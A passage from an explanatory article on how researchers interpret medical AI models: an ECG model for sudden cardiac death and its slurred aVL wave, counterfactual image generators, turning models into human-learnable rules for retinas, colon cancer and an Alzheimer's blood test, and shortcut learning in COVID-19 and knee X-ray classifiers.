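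Another reviewer pointed out that in the Swedish data, recorded dangerous rhythms made up a smaller share of the combined total of rhythms and sudden deaths as predicted risk rose. The highest-risk group might therefore include more deaths that a defibrillator could not prevent. The team replied that some patients die before anyone records the rhythm, and showed in a simulation that testing the riskiest tenth only about 10% less often would produce the same pattern. Missed recordings could therefore explain the pattern, but the simulation doesn't rule out the reviewer's explanation. The team agreed to mention both in the paper.

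### The slurred wave in lead aVL

A standard ECG shows the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles, called leads. The tall spike in each heartbeat, the QRS complex, appears when the main pumping chambers activate. Its upward peak is the R wave, and the dip that often follows is the S wave. Lead aVL shows this activity from the direction of the left shoulder.

According to the podcast Code & Cure, the team's generator was a variational autoencoder, a type of the encoder and decoder described above. Guided by the risk model, it morphed real low-risk traces into high-risk ones. Many of the changes were already familiar to cardiologists, but one was not. The Russian article *ИИ научился предсказывать внезапную смерть* (2026) describes it as a slurred end to the R wave in lead aVL, in place of the usual sharp S wave.

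The slurring could be an artifact, because variational autoencoders tend to produce slightly blurred output, and a blurred heartbeat would look slurred. When a reviewer asked, the team said it had repeated the experiment several times and the change in aVL was consistently the most visible, but it judged this by eye. Repeating the experiment also wouldn't rule out an artifact if the generator blurred its output the same way each time.

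The team dealt with this problem by measuring two quantities in real patients. The first difference is how much the voltage changes from one sample to the next, and the second difference is how much that change itself changes. Take an invented sharp wave with voltages 5, 1, −3 and 0, and a slurred one with 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first differences are −4, −4 and 3 for the sharp wave, and −2, −2 and −1 for the slurred one. The second differences are 0 and 7 for the sharp wave, and 0 and 1 for the slurred one. A slurred wave therefore has smaller values of both, in magnitude.

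In real Swedish ECGs, smaller first differences in aVL did go with more sudden deaths. One reviewer noted that a missing S wave in aVL can also accompany a block in part of the heart's wiring, which tilts the overall direction of its electrical activity. The team had already adjusted for this tilt, heart rate and the standard ECG intervals, and now reported the effects of the first difference and the tilt side by side. A first difference one standard deviation smaller went with about 0.10 percentage points more risk of sudden death in a year. The corresponding figure for the tilt was 0.08. The average risk was 0.52%, so both effects are modest but not trivial, and the new feature adds about as much useful information as one cardiologists already knew. The second difference in aVL had a weaker link with sudden death, which could have been chance after the same adjustments.

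### How much of the model the slurring explains

The reviewers also asked how much of the model's accuracy came from aVL. The team calculated the same measures in every lead and trained twelve new networks, each on a single lead. All these results come from the draft. The last column shows how many sudden deaths followed within a year among the 1.8% of recordings each method ranked riskiest.

| Method | AUC | Sudden deaths in riskiest 1.8% |
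|---|---|---|
| First difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Second difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| Network trained on aVL alone | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Network trained on all twelve leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |

*Figures from the Peer Review File.*

Choosing people by their slurring alone finds a group with about three times the average risk, while the full model finds one with nearly twelve times the average. Under the bell-curve formula given earlier, an AUC of 0.58 corresponds to a gap of 0.29 standard deviations between the two groups, and an AUC of 0.84 to a gap of 1.41. Slurring does predict risk, but most of the model's predictive power comes from something else. In the *Peer Review File*, the team calls the two measures simple proxies for the shape, and the shape only a part of the signal.

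The information isn't concentrated in aVL either. The single-lead networks had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82, with aVL towards the lower end. Even the slurring measures worked about as well in most other leads as in aVL. After the adjustments, the first difference was more strongly linked to sudden death in leads III, V5 and V6 than in aVL. The team admitted that this challenged its earlier belief, since the change in aVL had looked so striking.

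This is partly because the machine calculates six of the twelve leads, including aVL, from only two independent measurements, so anything visible in aVL must leave traces in its neighbours. But V5 and V6 come from separate electrodes on the chest, so the calculation doesn't explain the signal there. The team suggests that the slurring reflects a process spread throughout the heart muscle, and that people notice it most easily in one lead.

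The slurring could also come from the ECG machines, which filter their recordings to remove noise. A heavy filter smooths sharp waves in every lead at once, so if wards with sicker patients used different settings, slurring could predict death without reflecting anything about the heart. The model's success in two other countries makes this less likely for the model as a whole, but the regression results for the slurring come only from Sweden. The team did not release the trained model, citing uncertainty about European privacy law, but anyone with ECGs and outcomes can repeat the slurring measurements elsewhere by calculating the first and second differences.

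Like the retrained models in the heat map tests, each single-lead network is a different model from the original, so these results don't show how much the twelve-lead model relied on each lead.

### Scarring and defibrillators

Scientific American reports that slurring in the trace suggests the electrical signal breaks up as it crosses the heart muscle. Magnetic resonance scans of some high-risk patients showed subtle, diffuse scarring, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. This makes the explanation biologically plausible, but no one has confirmed it with biopsies, and Obermeyer calls it preliminary. The team proposes comparing traces with tissue samples, which would test it directly.

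The evidence that these patients would benefit from defibrillators is also indirect. High-risk patients who already had a defibrillator were 54.4% less likely to die suddenly than the team expected, given their risk and the usual pattern among people with defibrillators. If the device caused the entire reduction, implanting one in all 2,200 people flagged per 100,000 would prevent about 84 sudden deaths in the first year, or one for every 26 implants.

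But doctors had chosen who got a defibrillator, partly because of facts that neither the ECG nor the LVEF captures. In the draft, patients outside the high-risk group who had a defibrillator were more likely to die suddenly than those without one. The team attributes this to doctors being good at spotting people in danger. If so, the selection was strong enough to make a protective device look harmful, and a bias that strong could also distort the 54.4%. In the method's favour, when the team applied it to patients with reduced LVEF, the estimated benefit was close to what randomised trials had found. The team says only new randomised trials can settle whether defibrillators help the patients its model flags.

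Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center who took no part in the study, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose candidates for a defibrillator. Obermeyer agrees that nobody should get a defibrillator because of the model alone. He would use the model to decide who gets further tests, and says that for this purpose "you don't have to believe the AI at all." The tuberculosis-sniffing rats are used in a similar way, except that no laboratory test can confirm a future cardiac arrest.

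### Changing one attribute at a time

An earlier method from Google tries to separate the changes that Obermeyer's team let the generator make all at once. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, trained a generator called StylEx to reproduce an image so that the classifier responds to the copy as it does to the original. Having to match the classifier's response pushes the generator to include details that affect that response, even if they hardly affect how the image looks.

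The software then raises and lowers each number in the generator's code while keeping the others fixed, and records how much the classifier's output changes. It keeps the numbers with the largest effects across many images and discards any that raise the score in some images and lower it in others. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then looks at the altered images for each remaining number and tries to identify what that number controls.

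Lang and colleagues applied this method to eight prediction tasks using retinal photographs, photographs of the front of the eye, and chest X-rays. Some tasks served as checks because doctors already knew the visual signs. For cataracts, the generator drew the spoke-shaped opacities that ophthalmologists look for, and for abnormal chest X-rays it enlarged the heart.

The results for sex are more relevant here, since ophthalmologists can't tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph. When the generator made the blood vessels of the choroid, the layer beneath the retina, more visible, the classifier's prediction moved towards male. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel suspected that the result was due to the particular people in the UK Biobank data, perhaps because short-sightedness or pigmentation differed between the men and women. So the method identified a feature that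 affected the classifier, but didn't establish that this feature differs between the sexes in general.

Other attributes had little to do with the body. One classifier predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the front of the eye. The generator raised the classifier's score by drawing thicker eyeliner. Anaemia is common in women of reproductive age, and the same change also raised the predicted chance that the patient was female. Ophthalmologists had guessed that mascara might reveal a patient's sex in retinal photographs, and here the makeup was visible in the generated images.

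Another classifier predicted poorly controlled diabetes. A pale ring around the cornea lowered its score, even though the ring becomes more common with age and blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel noticed that the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained may have been unusually healthy. If so, the classifier had learned a pattern produced by the programme's referral rules.

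In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (2023), Alex DeGrave and colleagues used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers that separate melanomas from harmless look-alikes. Dermatologists examined the altered images and described what had changed. The classifiers responded to pigment patterns in the lesion, which dermatologists also use, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

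Dermatologists could tell the good features from the bad ones because they know what melanoma looks like. A cardiologist who has never seen a slurred wave linked to sudden death lacks the knowledge to judge whether that wave is a discovery or a shortcut.

### How the drawings can mislead

A generator can't reveal a signal it hasn't learned to draw. In the invented picture with 10,000 pixels, the difference between the groups accounts for only 0.01% of the variation in each pixel, so a generator trained only to copy pictures could leave it out and still copy them almost as accurately. The altered pictures would then show whatever else affects the classifier, but not the main signal. The extra requirement in StylEx reduces this risk, but Lang and colleagues note that the method needs a lot of data and works poorly on images that vary widely in background, pose and distance. It can also produce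 unrealistic pictures if a change is too large.

The drawings can also point to the wrong feature when several change together. Suppose that wide waves are usually tall as well, with a correlation of 0.8, and that height is linked to death only through its correlation with width. A generator that has learned to vary the two together will draw high-risk waves that are both wider and taller. A cardiologist might notice the height and measure it in patients. If the people who die have waves that are half a standard deviation wider on average, their waves will also be $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ standard deviations taller. Height alone then predicts death with an AUC of 0.61, not much below the 0.64 for width, so checking it in real patients would seem to confirm the mistake. A regression that included both would expose the mistake, but only if someone had thought to measure width. Obermeyer's team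 did this for the tilt of the heart's electrical axis and several other known features, but could not do it for features nobody has named.

Changing one number in the code at a time is of limited help, because a single number can still control several things in the picture.

Even if the drawing is accurate, people have to describe it, and they may do so inconsistently. Lang and colleagues found that the brightness of a chest X-ray affected whether the classifier called it abnormal, but they describe the high-scoring images as over-exposed in their results section and underexposed in their abstract. For other attributes, the experts could see the change in the animation but couldn't describe or explain it. Someone might still learn to recognise such a change with practice, but they couldn't write it into a formula or a textbook.

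Explanations of why a feature matters are even easier to produce. In X-rays, a higher collarbone made a classifier less likely to predict that the patient was Black. The panel first suggested that these were portable X-rays taken at the bedside, in which the collarbone sits higher. But Black patients are in hospital more often, which would produce the opposite effect. The panel then noted that white patients made up a larger share of the bedside X-rays in this dataset, which would fit the result. This explanation may be correct, but if a panel can explain a result in either direction, its explanation needs a separate test, such as retraining the classifier on standard X-rays only.

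### Methods that draw nothing

Some newer methods for ECGs avoid these problems by not using a generator. Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, look at the network's internal response at each moment of the trace and group similar responses. This divides the heartbeat into segments that the network responds to differently, shows how each contributes to the prediction, and estimates how certain the grouping is. The traces are all real, so they are not blurred by a generator, but like a heat map, the segments only show people where to look.

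*Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (2026) takes the opposite approach and starts from features that already have names. A network first scores each ECG for a range of standard diagnoses. A second model then adds up a separate contribution from each score:

$$\text{risk score} = \beta_0 + s_1(h_1) + s_2(h_2) + \dots$$

Here $h_1$ might be the network's score for an irregular rhythm, and the curve $s_1$ shows how that score affects the estimated risk of structural disease, such as a faulty valve. A cardiologist can see how much each named finding contributed, although the network that produces the scores is opaque. The model can reveal that a familiar finding predicts an unexpected disease, but it could not have revealed the slurred wave, because none of the standard diagnoses describes one. Now that Obermeyer's team has a formula for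 the slurring, a developer could add it as another term.

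## Experiments that turn the signal into a rule or a skill people can learn

Measuring the slurred wave in lead aVL with a formula is a form of distillation, replacing a complex model with a simpler rule or measurement that keeps as much of the model's accuracy as possible. Other teams have tried this with retinal photographs, slides of colon cancer and blood samples, and some have then taught people what they found. A rule that people can apply is usually less accurate than the model, and the difference roughly indicates how much of the signal nobody has yet described in terms people can use.

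### Measuring how much a rule keeps

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so only the part above 0.5 reflects any skill. This suggests a simple measure:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{AUC of rule} - 0.5}{\text{AUC of model} - 0.5}$$

Suppose a model predicts strokes from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.90, and a rule based on the width of one blood vessel reaches 0.70 on the same patients. Chance is an AUC of 0.50, so the rule keeps $0.20 / 0.40$, or 50%, of the model's performance above chance. The measurement of slurring in aVL has an AUC of 0.58 and the full network has 0.84, so the measurement keeps 24%.

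The measure means little unless the rule and the model are tested on the same patients, because an AUC depends on which patients are tested. The 50% figure also depends on the scale used. Under the bell-curve formula given earlier, an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a gap of 1.81 standard deviations between the two groups, and an AUC of 0.70 to a gap of 0.74, so measured in standard deviations the rule keeps 41% of the gap rather than 50%.

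More importantly, a rule can keep a large share of the model's accuracy without using the same information. By this measure, the SCORE risk calculator keeps 110% of the accuracy of Google's network for predicting heart attacks and strokes (0.72 against 0.70), although it doesn't use retinal photographs. If the share is high, a clinic could probably do without the model, but researchers have to compare the rule's outputs with the model's, patient by patient, to find out whether the rule explains the model.

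### From heat maps to a fifteen-minute lesson

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) made the most complete attempt using retinal photographs in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. The University of British Columbia group, which later studied diabetic eye disease, used a network's explanations as a source of ideas to test on other photographs. They worked in four phases and then taught people the results.

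In the first phase, the researchers trained a standard network on only 3,306 photographs to tell men's retinas from women's. They used only healthy eyes because some eye diseases may be more common in one sex, and the network could have used signs of disease to predict sex. Its AUC was 0.658 on new images from a public collection and 0.728 on new images from Vancouver. A second network, trained on shuffled labels as a check, did no better than chance.

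In the second phase, the team looked at heat maps and at photographs that software had altered to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The heat maps highlighted the optic disc and the vessels. The photographs altered toward "male" gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc. From these impressions, the team wrote 14 hypotheses, such as that men's retinal vessels have more branches.

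Their heat maps relied partly on guided backpropagation, which had done badly in the randomisation test. That matters less in this design, because a hypothesis based on an unfaithful map then fails when tested. But a team can also overlook something because of a map. None of the 14 hypotheses concerned the angles between vessels, which Dieck and colleagues had found with occlusion maps, and only two concerned the macula.

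In the third phase, the team measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs, and nine differed between the sexes in the predicted direction. In the fourth, they measured those nine in another 400 photographs, and five of the differences replicated after correction for multiple tests. The table gives the gap between men and women in standard deviations, and the AUC that gap would produce by itself.

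| Feature of men's retinas | Gap in first 100 photographs | Gap in next 400 | AUC from the later gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels join or end | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

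*Gaps from Delavari and colleagues; AUCs calculated from them with the bell-curve formula.*

Every gap shrank, most by two-thirds or more. This is typical when researchers pick out the largest differences in a small sample, because some of those are large by chance. Without the fourth phase, the team would have reported nine features and greatly overstated most of the gaps. Of the five features that passed the statistical test, two (total length and vessel coverage) only just passed. The test also assumes that the photographs are independent, but the 500 photographs came from 367 patients, so these two results are less secure than they look.

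Twenty-six ophthalmologists then looked at 100 pairs of retinal photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and picked the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of training, with a presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with feedback, they were right 65.9% of the time. Thirty-one people with no experience of retinal photographs improved from 52.0% to 66.2%.

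Being right on 65.9% of pairs is equivalent to an AUC of 0.659, so the ophthalmologists did about as well as the network did on the public collection (0.658) and worse than it did on the Vancouver photographs (0.728). Delavari and colleagues say this is consistent with people having learned everything the team extracted from the network.

The network may use these five features, but the team showed only that they differ between men and women. It didn't test whether the network's score depends on them, for instance by checking whether the network rates eyes with more branches as more male. People and the network could have reached similar accuracy in different ways. VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), an account by the hospital research institute involved, quotes the team as saying that its work "opens the black box of AI". That claim is too strong for this evidence.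 The team used the network to learn something about retinas, which is arguably more useful than explaining the network.

The ophthalmologists' score is also slightly higher than the five features would predict. If the features were independent, the squares of their gaps would add up, giving a combined gap of 0.55 and an AUC of 0.65. Four of the five describe the same tree of vessels, so the true figure is probably lower. The ophthalmologists may have picked up something extra from the practice pairs, or the test pairs may have been unusually easy. The paper's main text doesn't give the source of the test pairs, and in the first 100 photographs, counting branches alone would have given an AUC of about 0.78. Repeating the lesson with photographs from another hospital would show which explanation is right.

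Participants in Dieck and colleagues' online quiz on the vessel angle scored 54% on average. The quiz showed single photographs, which are harder to judge than pairs. The other lesson's score of 65.9% on pairs is equivalent to roughly 61% on single photographs, so the difference between the two lessons is about seven points. A few quiz participants scored around 70%, but with 210 people judging only 50 test photographs each, luck alone would produce some scores that high.

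In both experiments, ophthalmologists learned no better than other people. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job that normally takes long experience. Once researchers had identified the feature that matters and described it to novices, the novices did about as well as professionals. Finding the feature seems to be the hard part, and a model can help with that.

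### Small patches and careful measurements

Two other approaches to the retinal puzzle avoid post-hoc explanations. One is BagNet, the patch-scoring design described earlier. Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues trained one on UK Biobank photographs in *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets*, and it did about as well as a standard network. Patches from the optic disc mostly counted towards "male" and those from the macula towards "female".

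The BagNet scores each patch separately and still nearly matched the standard network, so local details must be enough for nearly all of that network's accuracy. The angle between two vessels can have contributed to the BagNet's result only where both fit in one patch, such as near the disc. The local details may still be invisible to people, since adding up patch scores would also work perfectly on the invented picture with 10,000 faint pixels. In that picture, though, every patch would matter equally, whereas most of the BagNet's evidence came from two places.

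Delavari and colleagues later found a similar split in people with diabetic eye disease, with heat maps highlighting the disc and outer vessels in men and the macula in women. Neither study identified which features make a macula look female.

The other approach starts from features that already have names. In 2020, Yamashita and colleagues measured vessel angles, the shape of the disc and the colours around it in 112 healthy volunteers, 76 men and 36 women. They did not try to trace what any network was doing. A regression formula with seven terms distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.779. The abstract calls this a "discrimination accuracy rate" of 77.9%, and others have repeated it as the share of correct answers. The distinction matters because answering "man" every time would have been right for 68% of these volunteers.

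The formula is short enough for anyone to check. With the printed constant of −1.27, it gives a typical woman from the study a more than 99.99% chance of being a man. The decimal point is probably in the wrong place, because a constant of −12.7 would give a typical man 82% and a typical woman 55%, which is reasonable for a group that was two-thirds male. Such an error would be much harder to notice among a network's millions of parameters.

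The volunteers were young, Japanese and mostly short-sighted. Delavari and colleagues object that the study compared about 40 measurements in the same small group without correcting for the number of tests. The later 42-measurement index did about as well in older people, which makes a fluke less likely. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* found that people of either sex with longer eyeballs tend to have more masculine retinas. The index may therefore partly measure the size of the eye.

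The approaches also agree on the area around the optic disc, which was darker in men in Vancouver and had less green and blue light in men in Japan. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that men have a thinner choroid, so the red of its large vessels shows through. This matches the StylEx result for the choroidal vessels, which now seems less likely to be specific to the UK Biobank data.

Still, an expert needed about ten minutes to measure one photograph. To use such a rule, a clinic would have to automate the measuring and would again depend on software, though people could check each step.

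### A feature that pathologists learned from a model

The best evidence that a rule can keep most of a model's accuracy comes from colon cancer. After surgery, doctors must decide who needs chemotherapy, and patients at the same stage can have very different outcomes. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed a model on slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria, to predict who would die of the cancer. Its label was the recorded cause of death rather than a pathologist's reading. Its AUC for five-year survival was 0.698 on 1,239 other patients from the same years and 0.686 on 738 more recent patients.

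The team then asked what determined the model's scores. Standard facts such as the patient's age and how far the tumour had spread accounted for only 18% of the variation in the scores. The team next used another network to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups by appearance, and measured how much of each group a patient's slides contained. These amounts accounted for 73% of the variation in the older cases and 80% in the newer ones. Ten of them alone accounted for 57% and 61%, respectively.

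This is the patient-by-patient comparison that the retinal study lacked, and it gives good reason to think that the groups describe much of what the model responds to. Some of that isn't biological, since one of the ten groups consisted of out-of-focus regions.

Pathologists reviewed typical patches from the ten groups. In the group most strongly associated with a high risk score, small clusters of abnormal tumour cells lay next to fat, which the team called the tumour-adipose feature. The amount of this feature in each patient, measured by software, predicted survival on its own with an AUC of 0.661 in the older cases and 0.682 in the newer ones. After practising on example patches, people recognised the feature with 87.0 to 95.5% accuracy.

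Recognising a patch that someone else has chosen is easier than finding the feature on a whole slide. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues therefore had pathologists score archived cases from 2013 to 2015 that had not been used in the earlier work. The pathologists agreed well enough for the team to call the scoring reproducible, and their scores separated patients with better survival from those with worse. The team says more work is needed to make the scoring reproducible across hospitals and to understand the feature's biology. A later review, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, reports that widespread contact between tumour and fat is associated with a higher risk than contact in a single spot, as one would expect if the feature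 matters.

Google staff built the model and helped write both papers. In *Learning from deep learning* (2023), Google describes the work as the first demonstration, to its knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The feature's novelty is debatable, because another group of pathologists, using ordinary microscopes, also described direct contact between tumour cells and fat, which they called SARIFA. In *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, that group says the two features are very similar but not identical, and that both groups published in the same year.

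People and a network found this feature separately, which makes the finding more trustworthy. This also shows that the feature was visible all along, although most pathologists hadn't learned to notice it. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* adds that, among 196 other patients, tumours with either version of the feature also got higher deep-learning risk scores. All the studies of tumour-fat contact in the review used past cases, so doctors don't yet know whether using it to choose treatment would help anyone.

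### Inside a blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described an attempt to find a rule by examining a model's internal numbers. Goodfire makes tools for inspecting AI models, and its partner Prima Mente built the model, so both companies benefit if the method looks successful.

The model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters. It reads fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, along with their methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of it to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

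Goodfire first used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a known property from the model's internal numbers. The probes accurately recovered a fragment's length and methylation, but were worse at recovering where in the genome it came from. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to detect the disease.

To find out what the model used, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites the model's internal numbers as a much longer list with only a few entries active at once, in the hope that each entry will represent one recognisable thing. The team then calculated how strongly each entry affected the diagnosis, much as a gradient map does for pixels. Nine entries accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

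The team had expected methylation to matter most, since earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. Fragment length could plausibly carry information because DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, with 147 base pairs on each spool, or about 167 including the stretch that links it to the next. Fragment lengths therefore reflect how the DNA was packed and how the cell died. Goodfire suggests that unusually short fragments may come from cells whose gene regulation has gone wrong.

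The team then built a simple classifier. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features, and repeatedly resampled the 81 people to see which features were consistently useful. Eleven were, and the team combined them into a score using a standard regression. Goodfire tested the score on 25 people from a separate group, which differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed its members.

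| Simple classifier based on | AUC on the 25 people | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

*Figures from Goodfire.*

Goodfire doesn't report the full model's accuracy on these 25 people, so readers can't calculate how much of it the simple classifier kept. The evidence that fragment length carries over to new patients better than the older markers is also weak, because the margins of error overlap a lot and a few different patients could easily change the result.

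The team chose fragment length based on the model's internals before running this test, which supports the result. The score also failed to detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), so it doesn't seem to pick up brain disease in general. But as Goodfire acknowledges, fragment length could still reflect how the samples were collected. The company says tests on larger groups are under way and reports no replication by an outside team.

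### What the rules leave out

The table compares the results for which both AUCs are available.

| Rule or skill | Its AUC | Model's AUC | Share kept | Same patients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists after the lesson | 0.659 | 0.728 | 70% | Not stated |
| Seven-term retinal formula | 0.779 | 0.97 | 59% | No |
| Tumour next to fat, older cases | 0.661 | 0.698 | 81% | Yes |
| Tumour next to fat, newer cases | 0.682 | 0.686 | 98% | Yes |

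*Shares calculated from the AUCs. The 0.97 is from Poplin and colleagues; the other models come from the same studies as the rules.*

The retinal figures are the least reliable because they depend heavily on which network the ophthalmologists are compared with. They kept 70% of the accuracy of a network trained on a few thousand photographs, but only 34% of the accuracy of Google's stronger network, which was trained on about 1.8 million. The colon cancer figures come from a fairer comparison, but they are also uncertain. In the newer patients with stage III cancer, the feature had an AUC of 0.682 and the model 0.655, which would mean that the rule kept 117% of the model's accuracy above chance.

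The retinal rules may leave out some visible features that nobody has named, and the macula is the obvious place to look for them. Yamashita and colleagues also tried two more flexible ways of combining their measurements. These had AUCs of 0.791 and 0.740, and neither did significantly better than the regression. This suggests that the missing information is in features they didn't measure, although 112 people are too few for a flexible method to learn a complicated combination.

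Another part of the signal may consist of many small contributions. In the colon cancer study, ten groups of patches accounted for 57% of the variation in the older cases' scores, and adding the other 190 raised this only to 73%. Pathologists could describe each of those 190 groups, but no one could keep track of them all while looking at a slide. Software could, so this part of the signal can be explained even though people can't learn to apply it by eye.

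Some of the remaining signal in the retina may be too faint for anyone to see. Dieck and colleagues think the features their network used beyond the known ones may be "even unconceivable to us". The best evidence for this would be a strong model that could still tell men from women among people with the same score on every named feature, however many features researchers added. Nobody in these studies ran that test, which would require a model as accurate as Google's and a full set of measurements on the same photographs.

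Some of the lost accuracy may also not be worth keeping. If a model gains a little accuracy from blurred slides or one laboratory's habits, a rule that ignores them will look worse at that laboratory but hold up better elsewhere. The colon cancer figures fit this idea. The model's lead over the simple feature fell from 0.037 in patients from the same years as its training data to 0.004 in more recent patients, though the margins of error are wide enough that the drop could be due to chance.

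## Studies that found the model using the wrong signal

A model that relies on blurred slides or a laboratory's habits is using a shortcut. If a model is meant to detect something doctors can see, such as a broken rib, a radiologist may notice that it flags X-rays with no break. Nobody can check a model's output this way if the signal is imperceptible. Researchers have found shortcuts in such models by testing them at other hospitals, altering the images, or training them to predict things an image can't show.

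### COVID-19 models that recognised where an X-ray came from

In 2020 several teams reported networks that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learned. In the usual training data, patients with and without COVID-19 came from different places. The positive X-rays were 408 images from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. A network could get nearly every answer right by recognising the source. For comparison, the team built a second dataset from one region of Spain, with 1,596 positive X-rays from several hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from one hospital.

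Networks trained on either dataset did well on new X-rays from that dataset and much worse on X-rays from the other. Those trained on the first dataset lost half their predictive performance. Simpler networks had the same problem. The team also considered whether the test was unfair, since the cases published in scientific papers tend to be striking, while some Spanish patients with a positive swab may have had normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when the team counted as positive only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

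The team couldn't tell from the drop in accuracy what the networks were using, so they made heat maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. They also highlighted the edges of the image. The team also trained generators to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and positive ones as negative. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease, but they also changed the letters and edges.

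DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. Only four of these swaps raised the odds more for the negative image, and none lowered them more for the positive one. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual X-rays, so the typical effect may be smaller.

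The difference in patients' positions was similar in both datasets, so it could have helped the networks even at new hospitals. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a feature is either present or absent, and appears in a share $p_1$ of people with a disease and $p_0$ of people without it. A model that detects only this feature has

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_1 - p_0}{2}$$

If hospitals X-ray 80% of COVID-19 patients in bed but only 30% of other patients, a network that only recognises bedside X-rays will detect COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.75. It will have the same AUC at every hospital with the same rates of bedside X-rays, so external validation at those hospitals will make it look dependable.

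DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is likely, since half of that performance disappeared at other hospitals and some of the rest probably came from how patients were positioned, but they didn't measure how much positioning contributed.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one type of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate COVID-positive from COVID-negative X-rays in a dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of those three supplied the positive X-rays for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset, on which networks still learned shortcuts. Both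 results can be true because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative X-rays from another collection, and each detector finds only the shortcut it was built for.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and a colleague at Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans or beer. They deliberately chose outcomes that an X-ray can't show. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used over 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of joint disease. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

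Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes the results to factors such as the X-ray equipment and the clinic. A moderate difference between the clinics' patients is enough to produce figures like these. If 65% of people who avoid beans and 35% of people who eat them went to one clinic, a network that recognised only the clinic would have an AUC of 0.65. It would do equally well on new patients from the same clinics.

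The team tried to remove these cues, with only marginal success. Hill says that a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another that it had ignored, and that the networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. So a developer who corrects for the make of the scanner can't assume that the remaining accuracy comes from the patient's body.

Beer drinking is an imperfect test because men drink more beer than women and have larger knees. Part of the 0.73 may come from this anatomical difference, which would also be present at other hospitals. Even then, the model would be detecting the patient's sex rather than an effect of beer on the knee.

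Heat maps would not necessarily have helped. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 commentary on the language people use about AI, notes that the heat maps for the bean predictions were spurious.

### Mutations in cancer slides

Some cancer drugs work only on tumours with particular mutations, which laboratories identify with molecular tests. Papers in *Nature* and *Nature Medicine* reported that neural networks could identify mutations from ordinary tissue slides, which pathologists can't do by eye. The Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Explainable AI busts open black boxes* describes how Thomas Serre's group at Brown University checked this claim for KRAS, a gene whose mutations drive about a fifth of lung cancers.

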